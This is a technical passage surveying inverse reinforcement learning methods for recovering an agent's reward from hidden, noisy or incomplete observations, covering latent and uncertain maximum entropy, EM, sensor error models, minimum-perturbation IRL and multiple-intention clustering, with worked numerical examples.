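Some evidence comes from discrete models, though. In *Boltzmann Machine Learning with the Latent Maximum Entropy Principle*, Wang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2003) tested networks of on-off units, five visible and three hidden. The highest-entropy fit was better whether the network that generated the data had one, three or five hidden units. In the three-unit case, the lead lasted up to the largest sample, 1,000 observations. They used 100 random starts but only five repetitions for each sample size, and call the results anecdotal.

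Highest entropy also outperformed highest likelihood when both rules used the same penalty on large weights, so the penalty alone does not explain the advantage. Wang and colleagues compared the two rules in a language model trained on about 42 million words of newspaper text, using 20 random starts. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that remain likely options at each step, so lower is better. Highest entropy scored 106, highest likelihood 110, and a standard model without hidden topics 132. The gain over highest likelihood was small compared with the gain both rules had over the standard model.

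### Better predictions with a worse reward

Maximum likelihood can fit a preference to chance variation. Suppose an agent is indifferent among the three options and the observer sees only 20 choices. In about 30% of such records, the agent will take the middle option five times or fewer. For each of those records, maximum likelihood returns a θ with a magnitude of at least 0.96, which implies that the agent picks one particular end option about two-thirds of the time or more. The entropy rule correctly returns zero.

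However, in a small sample the entropy rule can predict choices better than maximum likelihood, even when it recovers the wrong reward. Let the true θ be 0.962 again, so that the middle option's true share is 0.25. With ten choices, the maximum-likelihood prediction of that share has an average squared error of 0.011. The entropy rule's θ = 0 predicts one-third whatever the data, with a squared error of 0.007. With 100 choices, the maximum-likelihood error falls to about 0.002, while the entropy rule's error stays at 0.007.

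Most of the experiments measured how well each rule did on the visible data, but a better score there doesn't show that a rule finds the right reward. θ = 0.962 and θ = −0.962 get the same score because both predict the visible record perfectly, even though they describe agents with opposite preferences.

A statistical estimate should at least converge to the best available model as data accumulate. Wang and colleagues had not proved this for the entropy rule in 2003, but their 2012 account of latent maximum entropy gives a sufficient condition, which is that the chosen model must fit the observed sample at least as well as the log-linear model that is best for the true distribution. They note that any solution meeting this condition is adequate, whether or not it has the highest entropy. The guarantee therefore depends on likelihood. In the three-option example, θ = 0 fails the condition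 and keeps predicting one-third however long the observer watches.

Choosing by entropy is better justified when the likelihood is flat. Suppose the observer adds a second feature, which is on when the agent takes the middle option. Every distribution with a middle share of 0.25 then fits the record equally well, including ones that put all the remaining probability on one end, so maximum likelihood can't choose among them. Maximum entropy splits the remainder evenly, giving 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, with a weight of −0.41 on the middle option and zero on the option number. This fits the data exactly without assuming a preference between two options that the observer can't tell apart.

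But the agent behind the record did have such a preference. The even split is a reasonable way to avoid claiming too much, though reporting it as a finding that the agent is indifferent would be a mistake. The example also weakens the maximum-likelihood conclusion that the agent must favour one end, because that conclusion depended on a feature list that couldn't describe an agent that simply dislikes the middle.

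### What the restart rule does

In Hidden Data EM, Bogert and colleagues apply the entropy rule only to the solutions that EM reaches from random restarts (ten in the drone experiment), which differs from the literal principle. In the three-option example, random starts lead away from θ = 0, so the literal maximum-entropy answer is never among the results. Because EM raises the likelihood first, the procedure avoids the worst misfit, but it doesn't guarantee the best fit, since one local maximum can have higher entropy and lower likelihood than another. In Wang and colleagues' mixture tests, the highest-entropy results had clearly lower likelihoods on the training data.

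When the best solutions are mirror images, their entropies are equal, so the rule can't distinguish between them. If each start is equally likely to be positive or negative, ten starts will reach both 0.962 and −0.962 with probability 511/512. Rounding error or the order of the runs then determines which one the observer reports.

A small change to the features breaks the tie without adding any evidence. Number the options 0, 1 and 3 instead, and let the observer again see only that the agent took option 1 on 25% of occasions. Two values of θ reproduce this record exactly:

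- θ = 0.43 gives shares of 0.16, 0.25 and 0.59, with an entropy of 0.955.
- θ = −1.06 gives shares of 0.72, 0.25 and 0.03, with an entropy of 0.689.

The restart rule returns 0.43, so the observer concludes that the agent likes high numbers. The negative solution has the same likelihood, so the record supports the opposite conclusion equally well. The rule chooses the positive solution because the spacing of the numbers gives it higher entropy.

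The drone experiment can't show whether the entropy rule was a good choice, because neither rival method used EM and Bogert and colleagues did not report a version that kept the run with the highest likelihood. The fugitive's visible movements may have constrained the weights so tightly that either rule would have picked an equally good run.

An observer could check this with little extra computation. As Wang and colleagues point out, the entropy of a finished run is log Z(θ) − θ·$\hat f$, and EM has already computed both terms. The likelihood is also easy to compute, because the E-step already needs the probability of each visible record to weight its completions. If the ten runs give a weight different signs but have nearly equal likelihoods, the record doesn't determine that sign. The restart rule discards this information by keeping a single run, whereas Bayesian methods can average over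 the competing rewards.

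## Noisy observations and known sensor errors

An observer who knows how often a noisy sensor makes each kind of error can allow for the errors without knowing which readings are wrong.

### The observation model as a matrix

We can write the observation model as a matrix M, with one column for each possible behaviour and one row for each signal. Each entry is the probability of its row's signal given its column's behaviour, so every column sums to 1. If the vector p gives the share of each behaviour, then q = Mp gives the share of each signal.

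Suppose a camera watches the three-option agent, identifies the chosen option correctly 80% of the time, and reports each of the other two 10% of the time:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The agent picks options 0, 1 and 2 with shares of 0.095, 0.25 and 0.655, so the camera reports them with shares of about 0.167, 0.275 and 0.558. Each reported share is 0.1 plus 0.7 times the true one, so the observer can recover the agent's shares exactly by subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.7.

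This works because the columns of M are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If two behaviour distributions p and p′ gave the same signals, M(p − p′) would be zero, which is possible with independent columns only if p = p′. *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* states the condition using the null space of M, the set of changes to p that leave the signals unchanged. If the null space contains only zero, unlimited data determine the behaviour, and noise only increases the sample size needed.

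An observer with the 80% camera needs about 2.5 times as many observations to estimate θ as precisely as with a perfect camera. A camera that is right 40% of the time requires about 120 times as many. If the camera is right one-third of the time, all three columns are the same and its reports contain no information.

When the columns are dependent, some behaviours produce signals with the same frequencies, so the observer can't tell them apart however long it watches. The sensor that showed only whether the agent took the middle option had dependent columns, because those for options 0 and 2 were equal. Columns can also be dependent when no two are equal. For example, a sensor might report "high" 20% of the time for option 0, 50% for option 1 and 80% for option 2, and "low" otherwise. An agent that always takes option 1 and an agent that tosses a coin between options 0 and 2 both produce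 "high" half the time. Any sensor with fewer signals than options has dependent columns, because its matrix has more columns than rows.

A behavioural model can sometimes make up for a sensor's limitations. The share of "high" reports is 0.2 plus 0.3 times the agent's mean option number, and in the log-linear model the mean determines θ. So the observer can recover θ even though the reports alone don't determine the agent's behaviour. The result then depends heavily on the log-linear form, which these reports can't test because any share of "high" reports between 20% and 80% fits some value of θ perfectly.

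For longer runs, each column of M stands for a whole trajectory. If the errors at different steps are independent and the matrix for a single step has linearly independent columns, so does the matrix for the whole run. But many sensors report only location, so the observer has to infer actions from changes in location. If the fugitive is in a corner of the grid and tries to move into either wall, it stays where it is. When slips are equally likely in each unintended direction, even a perfect location sensor can't show which wall the fugitive was heading for.

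### Ignoring the noise

An observer who trusts the 80% camera calculates a mean option number of 1.39 instead of 1.56 and fits θ = 0.62 instead of 0.96. Under the true weight, the agent is almost seven times as likely to take option 2 as option 0, but under the fitted weight it is only 3.5 times as likely. Sensor error therefore makes the agent's preference look weaker than it is, so a poor camera is a third possible explanation for a small θ, besides the mild preference and large random shocks covered in the earlier discussion of scale.

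More data would only make the observer more confident in 0.62. The fitted model predicts shares of 0.157, 0.294 and 0.549, which differ slightly from the reported ones. A standard test would need roughly 2,000 observations to have an even chance of detecting this difference, and detecting it would show only that something was wrong with the model.

The bias weakens the preference here because the errors are spread evenly. Uneven errors can make an indifferent agent appear to have a preference. Suppose an agent is indifferent among the three options and the sensor reports option 2 on 30% of the occasions when the agent takes option 1. The observed mean rises from 1 to 1.1, and the observer fits θ = 0.15 instead of 0.

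Replacing each signal with the behaviour most likely to have caused it, before estimating θ, changes nothing with the 80% camera. The most likely cause of each report is the option reported, so the estimate is still 0.62. Averaging over the possible causes makes the error worse if the observer gives the three options equal prior probability. Each report then counts as 0.8 of the reported option and 0.1 of each of the others, which applies the camera's errors a second time and lowers the estimate to 0.42.

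The mistake is assuming equal prior probabilities. This agent seldom takes option 0, so when the camera reports option 0, it is correct only 46% of the time. Interpreting the reports correctly therefore requires knowing the agent's policy, which depends on the θ being estimated. EM handles this circularity as it did for hidden data. Starting from θ = 0, it estimates 0.42 in the first round, uses that weight to reinterpret the reports and get 0.66 in the second, and converges to 0.96 in later rounds.

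### Three ways to include the sensor

In *Activity Forecasting*, Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012) used video to predict where people would walk. Their model was a hidden-variable MDP, in which the person knows their own position but the observer sees only an imperfect tracker's output. They applied the maximum-entropy model to the person's movements, with observations that depended only on the state. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* criticises the method for not using the learned model to improve the estimate of where the person had been. The 0.42 in the camera example shows how much an observer can lose by omitting this step.

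Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, let the signals depend on actions as well. Their observer is a robot hiding from a patrolling robot, which it can usually hear but not see. Sound intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a single reading gives some information about the patroller's position but little about what it is doing. Rising intensity suggests that the patroller is approaching, but the observer needs at least two readings to detect the rise, and a model with one reading per step can't supply them.

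Their solution was to treat the sound during each step as a continuous curve. For a robot moving in a straight line at constant speed, the squared distance to the listener is a quadratic function of time, so the intensity has the form

$$f(t) = \frac{k}{at^2+bt+c}$$

The observer fits this curve to the readings it has and uses the fitted parameters as the signal for that step. The curve also fills in missing readings.

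Shahryari and Doshi then maximise the entropy of signals and trajectories together. This causes a problem. Write h(τ) for the entropy of the signals when the agent follows trajectory τ. The joint entropy is

$$H(\text{signals},\tau) = H(\tau) + \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,h(\tau)$$

The second term favours trajectories that are hard to observe. If the feature averages are fixed and the observation model is known, the solution is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)+h(\tau)}$. Suppose two routes have the same reward, but the signals along one are 1 nat more uncertain. The model then makes that route 2.72 times as likely, even though the agent may not know it is being observed. The 2008 trajectory model had a similar fault, because chance events outside the agent's control affected the probabilities attributed to its choices.

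In practice, Shahryari and Doshi approximate the joint probability by $e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}$, divided by a constant. This expression doesn't depend on the signals, so taken literally it makes every signal equally likely whatever the agent did, which contradicts the observation model. The published extended abstract uses this formula to compute each trajectory's probability given the signals. The full version avoids the contradiction by using Bayes' rule to combine the observation model with the policy and the transition probabilities. The objection therefore applies more to the stated principle than to the algorithm in the full version.

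They compared their algorithm with one that picks the most likely state and action at each step separately. In simulations of a drone patrolling a corridor and a wheeled robot patrolling a hallway, their algorithm had lower inverse learning error as noise increased. In the hallway task, the learning robot also had a range finder, which it used when the patroller was in sight, and adding the microphone improved its results. In trials with physical robots, the learner had 30 minutes to listen, learn and reach a goal unseen. It succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with their algorithm, compared with 4 with the step-by-step method and 1 when it set off at a random time. Ten runs are too few to establish a difference between 7 and 4, since a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

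### Uncertain maximum entropy

Kenneth Bogert, Yikang Gui and Prashant Doshi (2022) removed the signals from the entropy. In their method, uncertain maximum entropy, only the distribution over the agent's behaviour is log-linear. The observation model is fixed and describes the sensor rather than the agent, and the observer uses it only to interpret the record.

With x for the behaviour, o for a signal and $\tilde q(o)$ for the share of the record in which o appears, the constraint is

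$$\sum_x p(x)\,f(x) = \sum_o \tilde q(o)\sum_x p(x\mid o)\,f(x)$$

The left side is the model's feature average. The right side is the average the observer would attribute to the agent after seeing the signals, where Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x\mid o) = \frac{P(o\mid x)\,p(x)}{\sum_{x'}P(o\mid x')\,p(x')}$$

As in latent maximum entropy, p appears on both sides, and the paper again uses a log-linear approximation fitted by EM. The observation model doesn't depend on θ, so it affects only the E-step.

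In *IRL with Partial Observations*, the argument for the constraint concerns unlimited data. Suppose p is the agent's true distribution. As the record grows, $\tilde q(o)$ approaches the true signal share $q(o) = \sum_x P(o\mid x)p(x)$, which is also the denominator in Bayes' rule. The two cancel:

$$\sum_o q(o)\sum_x \frac{P(o\mid x)\,p(x)}{q(o)}\,f(x) = \sum_x p(x)f(x)\sum_o P(o\mid x) = \sum_x p(x)f(x)$$

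The last step holds because the probabilities of all the signals add up to 1 for any behaviour. So the true distribution satisfies the constraint in the limit. It generally does not under the usual method, which replaces each signal with its most likely cause. In the camera example, this method's mean settles at 1.39, when the true mean is 1.56.

The derivation shows that the true θ satisfies the constraint, but not that it is the only solution. For the agent seen only when it takes the middle option, θ = 0 also satisfies the constraint, even with unlimited data, although it predicts the wrong share of middle choices. To guarantee that the estimate approaches the true θ, the observer also needs signals that distinguish the candidate models and an algorithm that finds the best-fitting one.

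In a test on randomly generated problems, with 1,100 runs per sample size, uncertain maximum entropy kept improving with more observations until it matched a version given the exact signal probabilities. The most-likely-cause method stopped improving at a higher error.

### Tracking a fugitive by radio

The paper's main experiment uses the fugitive example again, but now a radio tower picks up pings from a tracking device hidden on the fugitive. The world has 11 states and four moves, each of which works 90% of the time. The fugitive may start anywhere and is heading for one of two safe houses, and the observer has to learn which one. There are 12 signals, one for each state and one for "no ping received". The reported positions become less accurate with distance from the tower, and pings from behind a mountain range often go missing.

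The researchers tested a low and a high noise setting, averaging inverse learning error over 800 trials for the first and 160 for the second. They compared five methods, all based on maximum causal entropy:

| Method | What it does with the signals | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| True trajectories | Uses the fugitive's real movements instead | Best case, for reference | Best case, for reference |
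| Most likely state | Replaces each signal with one state, and records a missed ping as the wrong safe house | No improvement with more data | Little improvement after the first few trajectories |
| Discarding missed pings | Trusts the pings received and leaves gaps for the rest | Stopped improving after very few trajectories | Little improvement after the first few |
| Hidden Data EM, adapted | Trusts the pings received and fills the gaps by EM | Improved at first, then stopped at a relatively high error | Little improvement after the first few |
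| Uncertain maximum entropy | Weighs every state by the observation model and the learned policy | Learned accurately | Learned accurately |

Hidden Data EM was designed for occlusion and is less suited to this problem because it treats every ping received as correct and every missed ping as uninformative. In fact, a missed ping is evidence of where the fugitive is. Suppose pings are missed half the time when the fugitive is behind the mountains and a tenth of the time when it is elsewhere. If the fugitive was equally likely to be in either place, a missed ping raises the probability that it is behind the mountains to five-sixths.

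The experiment is good evidence that an observer should model sensor errors. It is weaker evidence that uncertain maximum entropy is the best way to do so, because none of the rival methods used the full observation model. The researchers describe the most-likely-state method, with its absurd treatment of missed pings, as an unrealistic worst case. The observer also knew the exact probability of every signal and slip.

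### Behaviour as a message

Bogert and Matthew Kothe later described the problem as communication over a noisy channel. The agent's behaviour is the message, the sensor is the channel, and the signals are the channel's output. Their version accepts only log-linear models that reproduce the signal shares exactly, so that Mp = $\tilde q$.

Suppose a source sends one of three messages, and the signals show only that the first makes up 75% of the total. Every distribution (0.75, 0.25 − c, c) with c between 0 and 0.25 fits. Of these, (0.75, 0.125, 0.125) alone has the highest entropy, because it splits the remainder evenly.

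The log-linear requirement can change this answer. If the only feature is the message's number, each message's probability must be the same multiple of the one before, and the only distribution that fits is about (0.75, 0.20, 0.05). In the random problems used to test the method, the true distribution had this log-linear form. *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* found that imposing the form reduced the average divergence from the truth by 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the numbers of features and signals. With ten different signals the reduction was at most 0.09, because a more informative sensor leaves less of the distribution undetermined.

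An earlier version of the paper kept the 2022 constraint but acknowledged that a distribution could satisfy it without reproducing the signals. It called such solutions degenerate and conjectured that, unless the sensor is completely uninformative, for every degenerate solution there is another solution that reproduces the signals and has higher entropy. A search through the experimental results found no counterexample. However, θ = 0 in the middle-option example is a counterexample, because it fails to reproduce the signals and no distribution has higher entropy. The search probably missed such cases because EM moves away from them.

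Requiring an exact match removes the degenerate solutions, but small samples can make an exact match impossible. The 80% camera reports every option at least 10% of the time on average, whatever the agent does. Yet in about 16% of records of ten choices by our agent, it never reports option 0, and no behaviour can match that share of zero. The log-linear form makes an exact match harder still, because a single weight θ can't usually match two independent shares at once. The researchers therefore also tested a relaxed version of the principle. It needed about 4,000 observations to show a statistically significant advantage over one simpler method with one feature and two signals, and about 8 million with one feature and ten signals. With seven or more features, it usually showed no such advantage even with 16 million observations.

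### Is the answer unique?

The earlier middle-option example has tied solutions at θ = 0.962 and θ = −0.962, which contradicts the uniqueness claimed in a theorem and its corollary in the current version of *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*. The paper's appendix on the experiments describes the same program as non-convex, with a result that depends partly on the starting point. The researchers ran the solver from ten starting points for each problem and kept the feasible solution with the highest entropy.

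The theorem fails because its two requirements, reproducing the signals and being log-linear, are convex in different senses. Averaging the probabilities of two distributions that reproduce the signals gives another distribution that reproduces them. To combine two log-linear distributions into another log-linear one, we instead average their log-probabilities and rescale, which amounts to averaging their weights. In the example, averaging the two solutions' probabilities gives a distribution that is not log-linear, and averaging their weights gives θ = 0, which doesn't reproduce the signals.

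An exact tie needs some symmetry, like that between options 0 and 2. With the options numbered 0, 1 and 3, the two solutions had different entropies, so only one had the highest entropy. But the set still had two separate pieces, and a solver that started near the wrong piece could stay there.

The solution is unique under either of two conditions. If the columns of M are independent, only one distribution reproduces the signals. Otherwise, it is enough that the probability of each signal, as a function of behaviour, is a weighted sum of the features and a constant. The highest-entropy distribution that reproduces the signals is always log-linear in those signal probabilities, so under this condition it also meets the log-linear requirement. It is the only solution because entropy has only one maximum among the distributions that fit. The middle-option example fails the second condition because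 its only feature is the option number. Adding a feature for the middle option restores uniqueness, with the even split as the answer.

Both conditions depend only on the sensor and the features, so an observer can check them before collecting any data. Even when the distribution over behaviour is unique, the reward may not be, because potential shaping and redundant features leave the same ambiguity as they do with perfect observations.

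### When the observation model is wrong

All these methods rely on the observer's knowledge of the sensor. Suppose the camera is right 80% of the time, but the observer believes some other figure and fits θ by maximum likelihood to unlimited data:

| Accuracy the observer assumes | Recovered θ |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.76 |
| 80% (correct) | 0.96 |
| 70% | 1.30 |

An observer who overestimates the camera's accuracy will underestimate the preference, and vice versa. Correcting for noise can therefore do as much harm as ignoring it. Assuming that the camera is 70% accurate makes the estimate of θ too high by 0.34, an error the same size as the one from assuming a perfect camera.

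The record provides little evidence about which row is right. If the agent's shares could be anything, a perfect camera watching an agent with shares of 0.167, 0.275 and 0.558 would explain the reports exactly. The log-linear form rules that agent out, so in principle the observer can estimate the accuracy and θ together. But even if the agent fits the form perfectly, a standard test needs more than 5,000 observations to have a 50% chance of rejecting the 90% figure. A slight departure from the log-linear form could also be mistaken for a difference in the camera's accuracy.

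Calibration is more reliable, because the observer tests the sensor on known behaviour. With 100 labelled readings, an accuracy estimate of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, and an error of that size moves the estimate of θ by about 0.1 in either direction. Collecting more labelled readings reduces this uncertainty, but watching the agent for longer doesn't.

A correct error rate can still mislead if the errors are not independent. Shahryari and Doshi multiply the probabilities of the signals at separate steps, which assumes independence. Suppose the agent makes the same choice three times and the 80% camera reports option 2 each time. If the errors are independent, these reports favour option 2 over option 0 by 8³, or 512 to 1. If a badly placed lamp produces the same reading all three times, the last two reports add no evidence and the ratio is only 8 to 1, but multiplying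 the probabilities would still give 512 to 1.

Some sensors have too many possible signals to list a probability for each. Camera images are an extreme case, since almost all possible images will never occur. *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* instead uses the output of a trained classifier, such as a neural network, as the signal. The observer obtains the matrix M by running the classifier on labelled images and recording how often it gives each output for each true answer. This is safer than using the classifier's probabilities directly, because they partly reflect how common each answer was in its training data, which may not match the behaviour of the agent being watched.

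The researchers tested this on pictures of five coloured circles, each in one of five sizes, with later circles often covering earlier ones. They estimated M from 10,000 labelled pictures and tried to recover how often each size occurred. Correcting the network's output gave a significantly lower error than averaging it, but the error did not approach zero as the number of pictures grew. When they used the exact probability of each picture instead of the network, the method did about as well as an observer who knew the true sizes, so most of the remaining error came from the network and the estimate of M.

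## When the agent and the observer have different information

A record of an agent's behaviour can contain every action without error and still omit something the agent knew. In the medical example from Benac and colleagues, the database omits the low blood pressure that led doctors to give a quarter of patients treatment A instead of B. The observer therefore sees similar-looking patients who receive B three times as often as A. If each patient gets one treatment, a soft-optimal fit gives B an advantage of

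$$Q(B)-Q(A) = \log\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \log 3 \approx 1.10$$

The fitted advantage of 1.10 reflects how common low blood pressure is, not how much the choice of treatment matters. Suppose the right treatment beats the wrong one by g for every patient. Once g is large enough for doctors to choose almost perfectly, the fitted advantage is 1.10 whether g is 10 or 50. If 10% of patients had low blood pressure, it would be log 9, or 2.20. A hospital that chose treatments by the fitted reward would give B to everyone, which is wrong for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure.

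### Measuring how much could be missing

Benac and colleagues look for the smallest change to the reward, made separately for each trajectory, that would make the recorded actions look near-optimal. Their method, minimum-perturbation inverse reinforcement learning, uses the reward

$$r(z_n,x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k}\kappa(x,\mu_k)\,z_{n,k,a}$$

Here x is the recorded part of the state, and $\bar r$ is a base reward that all trajectories share. The latent factor $z_n$ is a set of coefficients for trajectory n that represents the omitted information. Each κ is a bell-shaped bump of height 1 centred at a point μ_k. Each coefficient therefore raises or lowers the reward of one action near one centre, for one trajectory.

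Phase 1 sets all the coefficients to zero and fits the base reward by maximum causal entropy. The transition probabilities are unknown, so the fit enforces the soft Bellman equations only approximately, on the recorded transitions. Phase 2 freezes the base reward and fits the coefficients and centres, with penalties for large coefficients and for moving the $z_n = 0$ policy away from the phase 1 policy. Any improvement in phase 2 should come from the latent factors, which explain only what the recorded data could not.

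In the treatment example, phase 1 gives B an advantage of 1.10. Suppose phase 2 has to give each patient's actual treatment a probability of 90%, which requires an advantage of log 9, or 2.20. The reward must shift by another 1.10 for a patient who received B, and by 3.30 for a patient who received A, because that shift must first cancel B's advantage. The average shift is 0.25 × 3.30 + 0.75 × 1.10 = 1.65. Benac and colleagues use an average of this kind, the mean total size of the coefficients, to measure how much information could be missing.

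The measure needs a fixed scale. If the reward contained a product φz with φ free to vary, z could shrink a thousandfold and φ grow a thousandfold without changing behaviour. Fixing the height of the bumps prevents this. The policy's temperature, which plays the role of the shock scale σ, must also stay fixed. Benac and colleagues set it to 0.3 throughout, and at that temperature the advantage of B is 0.33 and the average shift is 0.49. The size also depends on how closely the fit must match the actions. Requiring 99% instead of 90% would raise it from 1.65 to 4.05.

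They tested the method on simulated navigation, a cancer-treatment simulator and real intensive-care records. Accuracy is the share of actions that the fitted policy matched:

| Test | Accuracy with base reward only | Accuracy with latent factors | Average size of latent factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden choice | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked choices | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
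| Navigation, two independent choices | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, one feature hidden | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

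In the navigation tasks, the observer sees only the agent's position. The agent moves up to a central square and then turns left or right according to a hidden variable. In two of the tasks, the agent turns again later, according to the same variable in one task and an independent variable in the other. The accuracies in the table are for the places where the agent turns. Elsewhere, the base reward alone matched almost every action. The latent factor was about the same size in the two tasks with one hidden variable and more than twice as large in the task with two. The penalty doesn't guarantee this pattern, because two turns in different places can require separate coefficients even if one hidden variable controls both.

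In the cancer simulator, the agent decides each month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy. The latent factor grew as the researchers hid more of the patient's state. When the observer saw only the month, the base reward failed mainly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest perturbations appeared near those months.

The intensive-care data cover 1,684 admissions with low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians chose to give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. Adding features that predict treatment poorly hardly changed the size of the latent factor, but adding all the recorded features cut it by more than half. This is good evidence that the measure depends on relevant information and not just on the number of features.

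The rise in accuracy to about 90% is weaker evidence. With 30 centres and four actions, the method fits 120 coefficients to each admission, which has an average of about 59 recorded decisions. The penalty keeps most coefficients small, but accuracy is measured on the same decisions used to fit them, so it doesn't show how well the method would predict new decisions.

The measure also assumes that the experts are near-optimal. If the doctors in the treatment example really had been careless a quarter of the time, the average shift would still be 1.65. A large value therefore means that a lot of information must be missing if the doctors were right, but it can't show that they were right. Benac and colleagues suggest using the measure to decide how cautiously to treat a dataset, or whether to collect better data.

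### Different knowledge or different aims

Careless doctors or a missing column could explain the treatment data, but so could doctors who want different things. Let h be a fact that the agent knows and the observer doesn't, that stays constant during a trajectory and that doesn't affect the recorded transitions. A single reward r(x, h, a) is mathematically the same as a collection of rewards $r_h(x,a)$, one for each value of h. Agents who share an aim but know different things can therefore produce exactly the same records as agents with different aims. Outside evidence could distinguish the two cases. For example, doctors could treat simulated patients without seeing their blood pressure. If they had been relying on it, their choices would change.

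Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, take the view that the aims differ. They assume that each trajectory comes from one of K classes, each with its own reward weights θ_j, and that nobody has labelled the trajectories. The hidden data are the labels, so EM applies. The E-step computes the probability that trajectory i belongs to class j:

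$$w_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\pi_{\theta_j}(a\mid s)}{\sum_{l}\rho_l\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\pi_{\theta_l}(a\mid s)}$$

where ρ_j is the current estimate of the class's share. The M-step sets each share to the average of its probabilities and refits each class's reward, counting trajectory i with weight w_ij.

Suppose a quarter of doctors choose A 90% of the time, while the rest choose B 90% of the time. A doctor who prescribes A once belongs to the first group with probability 0.225/(0.225 + 0.075), or 75%. After three prescriptions of A in a row, the probability is 99.6%.

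Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried this on 12 trajectories across a small grid with puddles, five from an agent that avoided them and seven from one that ignored them. With K set to 5, EM found two distinct policies and three copies. For routes that either agent might have taken, it split the probability between classes. In a driving simulator, a person imitated four styles of driver, including one who avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road. The researchers evaluated a policy for a new trajectory in that style. Clustering the earlier trajectories gave better results than ignoring them or pooling them under one reward.

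EM is again sensitive to its starting point. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) starts it from an initial clustering of the trajectories by their features. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) replaces the fixed number of classes with a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows the number of classes to grow with the data.

An agent's goal may also change during a trajectory. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, let the reward function switch at any step, with a probability that can depend on observed conditions. The E-step computes how likely each reward function is to be active at each step, and a standard algorithm finds the most likely division of a trajectory into segments. If the probability of switching is zero, the method reduces to that of Babeş-Vroman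 and colleagues.

In one simulated grid, barriers made the agent more likely to give up and turn back. Nguyen and colleagues removed every trajectory that passed through one of the barrier squares, and the fitted model still predicted the agent's switching there accurately. They also fitted two rewards to the routes of 59 Singapore taxis with the same origin and destination, one for driving directly to the destination and one for detouring along particular roads. Drivers on a detour tended to keep detouring at low speed and to switch to the direct reward at high speed. The clustering method, which doesn't allow switching, found two versions of the direct reward and missed the detours.

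The switching model had the higher likelihood, but the researchers scored both models on all 59 routes, including those used for fitting, which favours the more flexible model. It is also unclear whether a switch reflects a change in the driver's aim. A driver who always wants the quickest route and can see the traffic ahead might make the same detours.

### What repeated observation can identify

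One decision per doctor can't separate careless doctors from doctors of different types, but several decisions can. In the example with A-leaning and B-leaning doctors, the chance that a randomly chosen doctor prescribes A is

$$0.25\times 0.9 + 0.75\times 0.1 = 0.30$$

The chance of prescribing A twice in a row is 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.21, and the chance of three times in a row is 0.183. If all doctors were the same and chose A independently each time with the same overall probability of 0.30, these chances would be 0.09 and 0.027. The economists' model of private shocks makes the same prediction for identical doctors facing the same recorded state, because it draws new shocks at every decision. An observer can therefore use repeated choices to detect a hidden factor that persists between decisions.

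Two decisions per doctor are enough to show that there is more than one type of doctor, but not to determine what the types are. For example, if 30% of doctors chose A 83% of the time and the rest chose it 7% of the time, the first two figures would still be 0.30 and 0.21, but the third would be 0.171 instead of 0.183. If there are exactly two types, the three figures determine the share of doctors in each type and each type's probability of choosing A. But many mixtures of three or more types also produce 0.30, 0.21 and 0.183, so these data show that there are at least two types but not how many.

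Bunting (2023), in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models*, explains that, in general, a short record of each agent can identify each type's choice probabilities and the distribution of types if the types respond differently enough to changes in circumstances. Researchers can't test this condition from the data, which usually give only a lower bound on the number of types. Bunting proves that the condition holds for a class of models with Gumbel shocks and rewards that are linear in the observed variables, some of which must vary continuously. In that class, the data also identify the number of types, if it is finite.

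Each type's reward is subject to the potential-shaping ambiguity even after its choices are identified. Bunting removes this ambiguity with the usual convention of fixing one action's reward at zero.

Hidden types can also look like habit. In the two-type example, a doctor who has just prescribed A prescribes it again 70% of the time, while one who has just prescribed B prescribes A next 13% of the time. An observer who assumed a single type would conclude that prescribing A makes doctors much more likely to prescribe it again, although earlier choices don't influence any doctor in the example. A longer record would show the observer the error, because the chance of a third A after two in a row is 87%, whereas it would stay at 70% if habit depended only on the last choice.

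The difference affects predictions, because if A were unavailable for a month, habit would reduce its use afterwards but stable differences between doctors would not. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) studies this problem for shoppers. "Unobserved heterogeneity" is economists' term for lasting differences between agents that the data don't record. The paper's method builds on an EM approach that Arcidiacono and Miller introduced in 2011, in which each latent type has its own reward parameters.

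Such models are slow to fit because each round of EM requires solving a planning problem for every type. Chen and colleagues run only a few steps of the solver each time. They prove that stopping early gives exactly the same estimates as solving the planning equations fully, provided the rewards are linear in the parameters and the equations are written in a suitable form. Fitting a model with ten types and 546,875 states took about 4.8 minutes on average.

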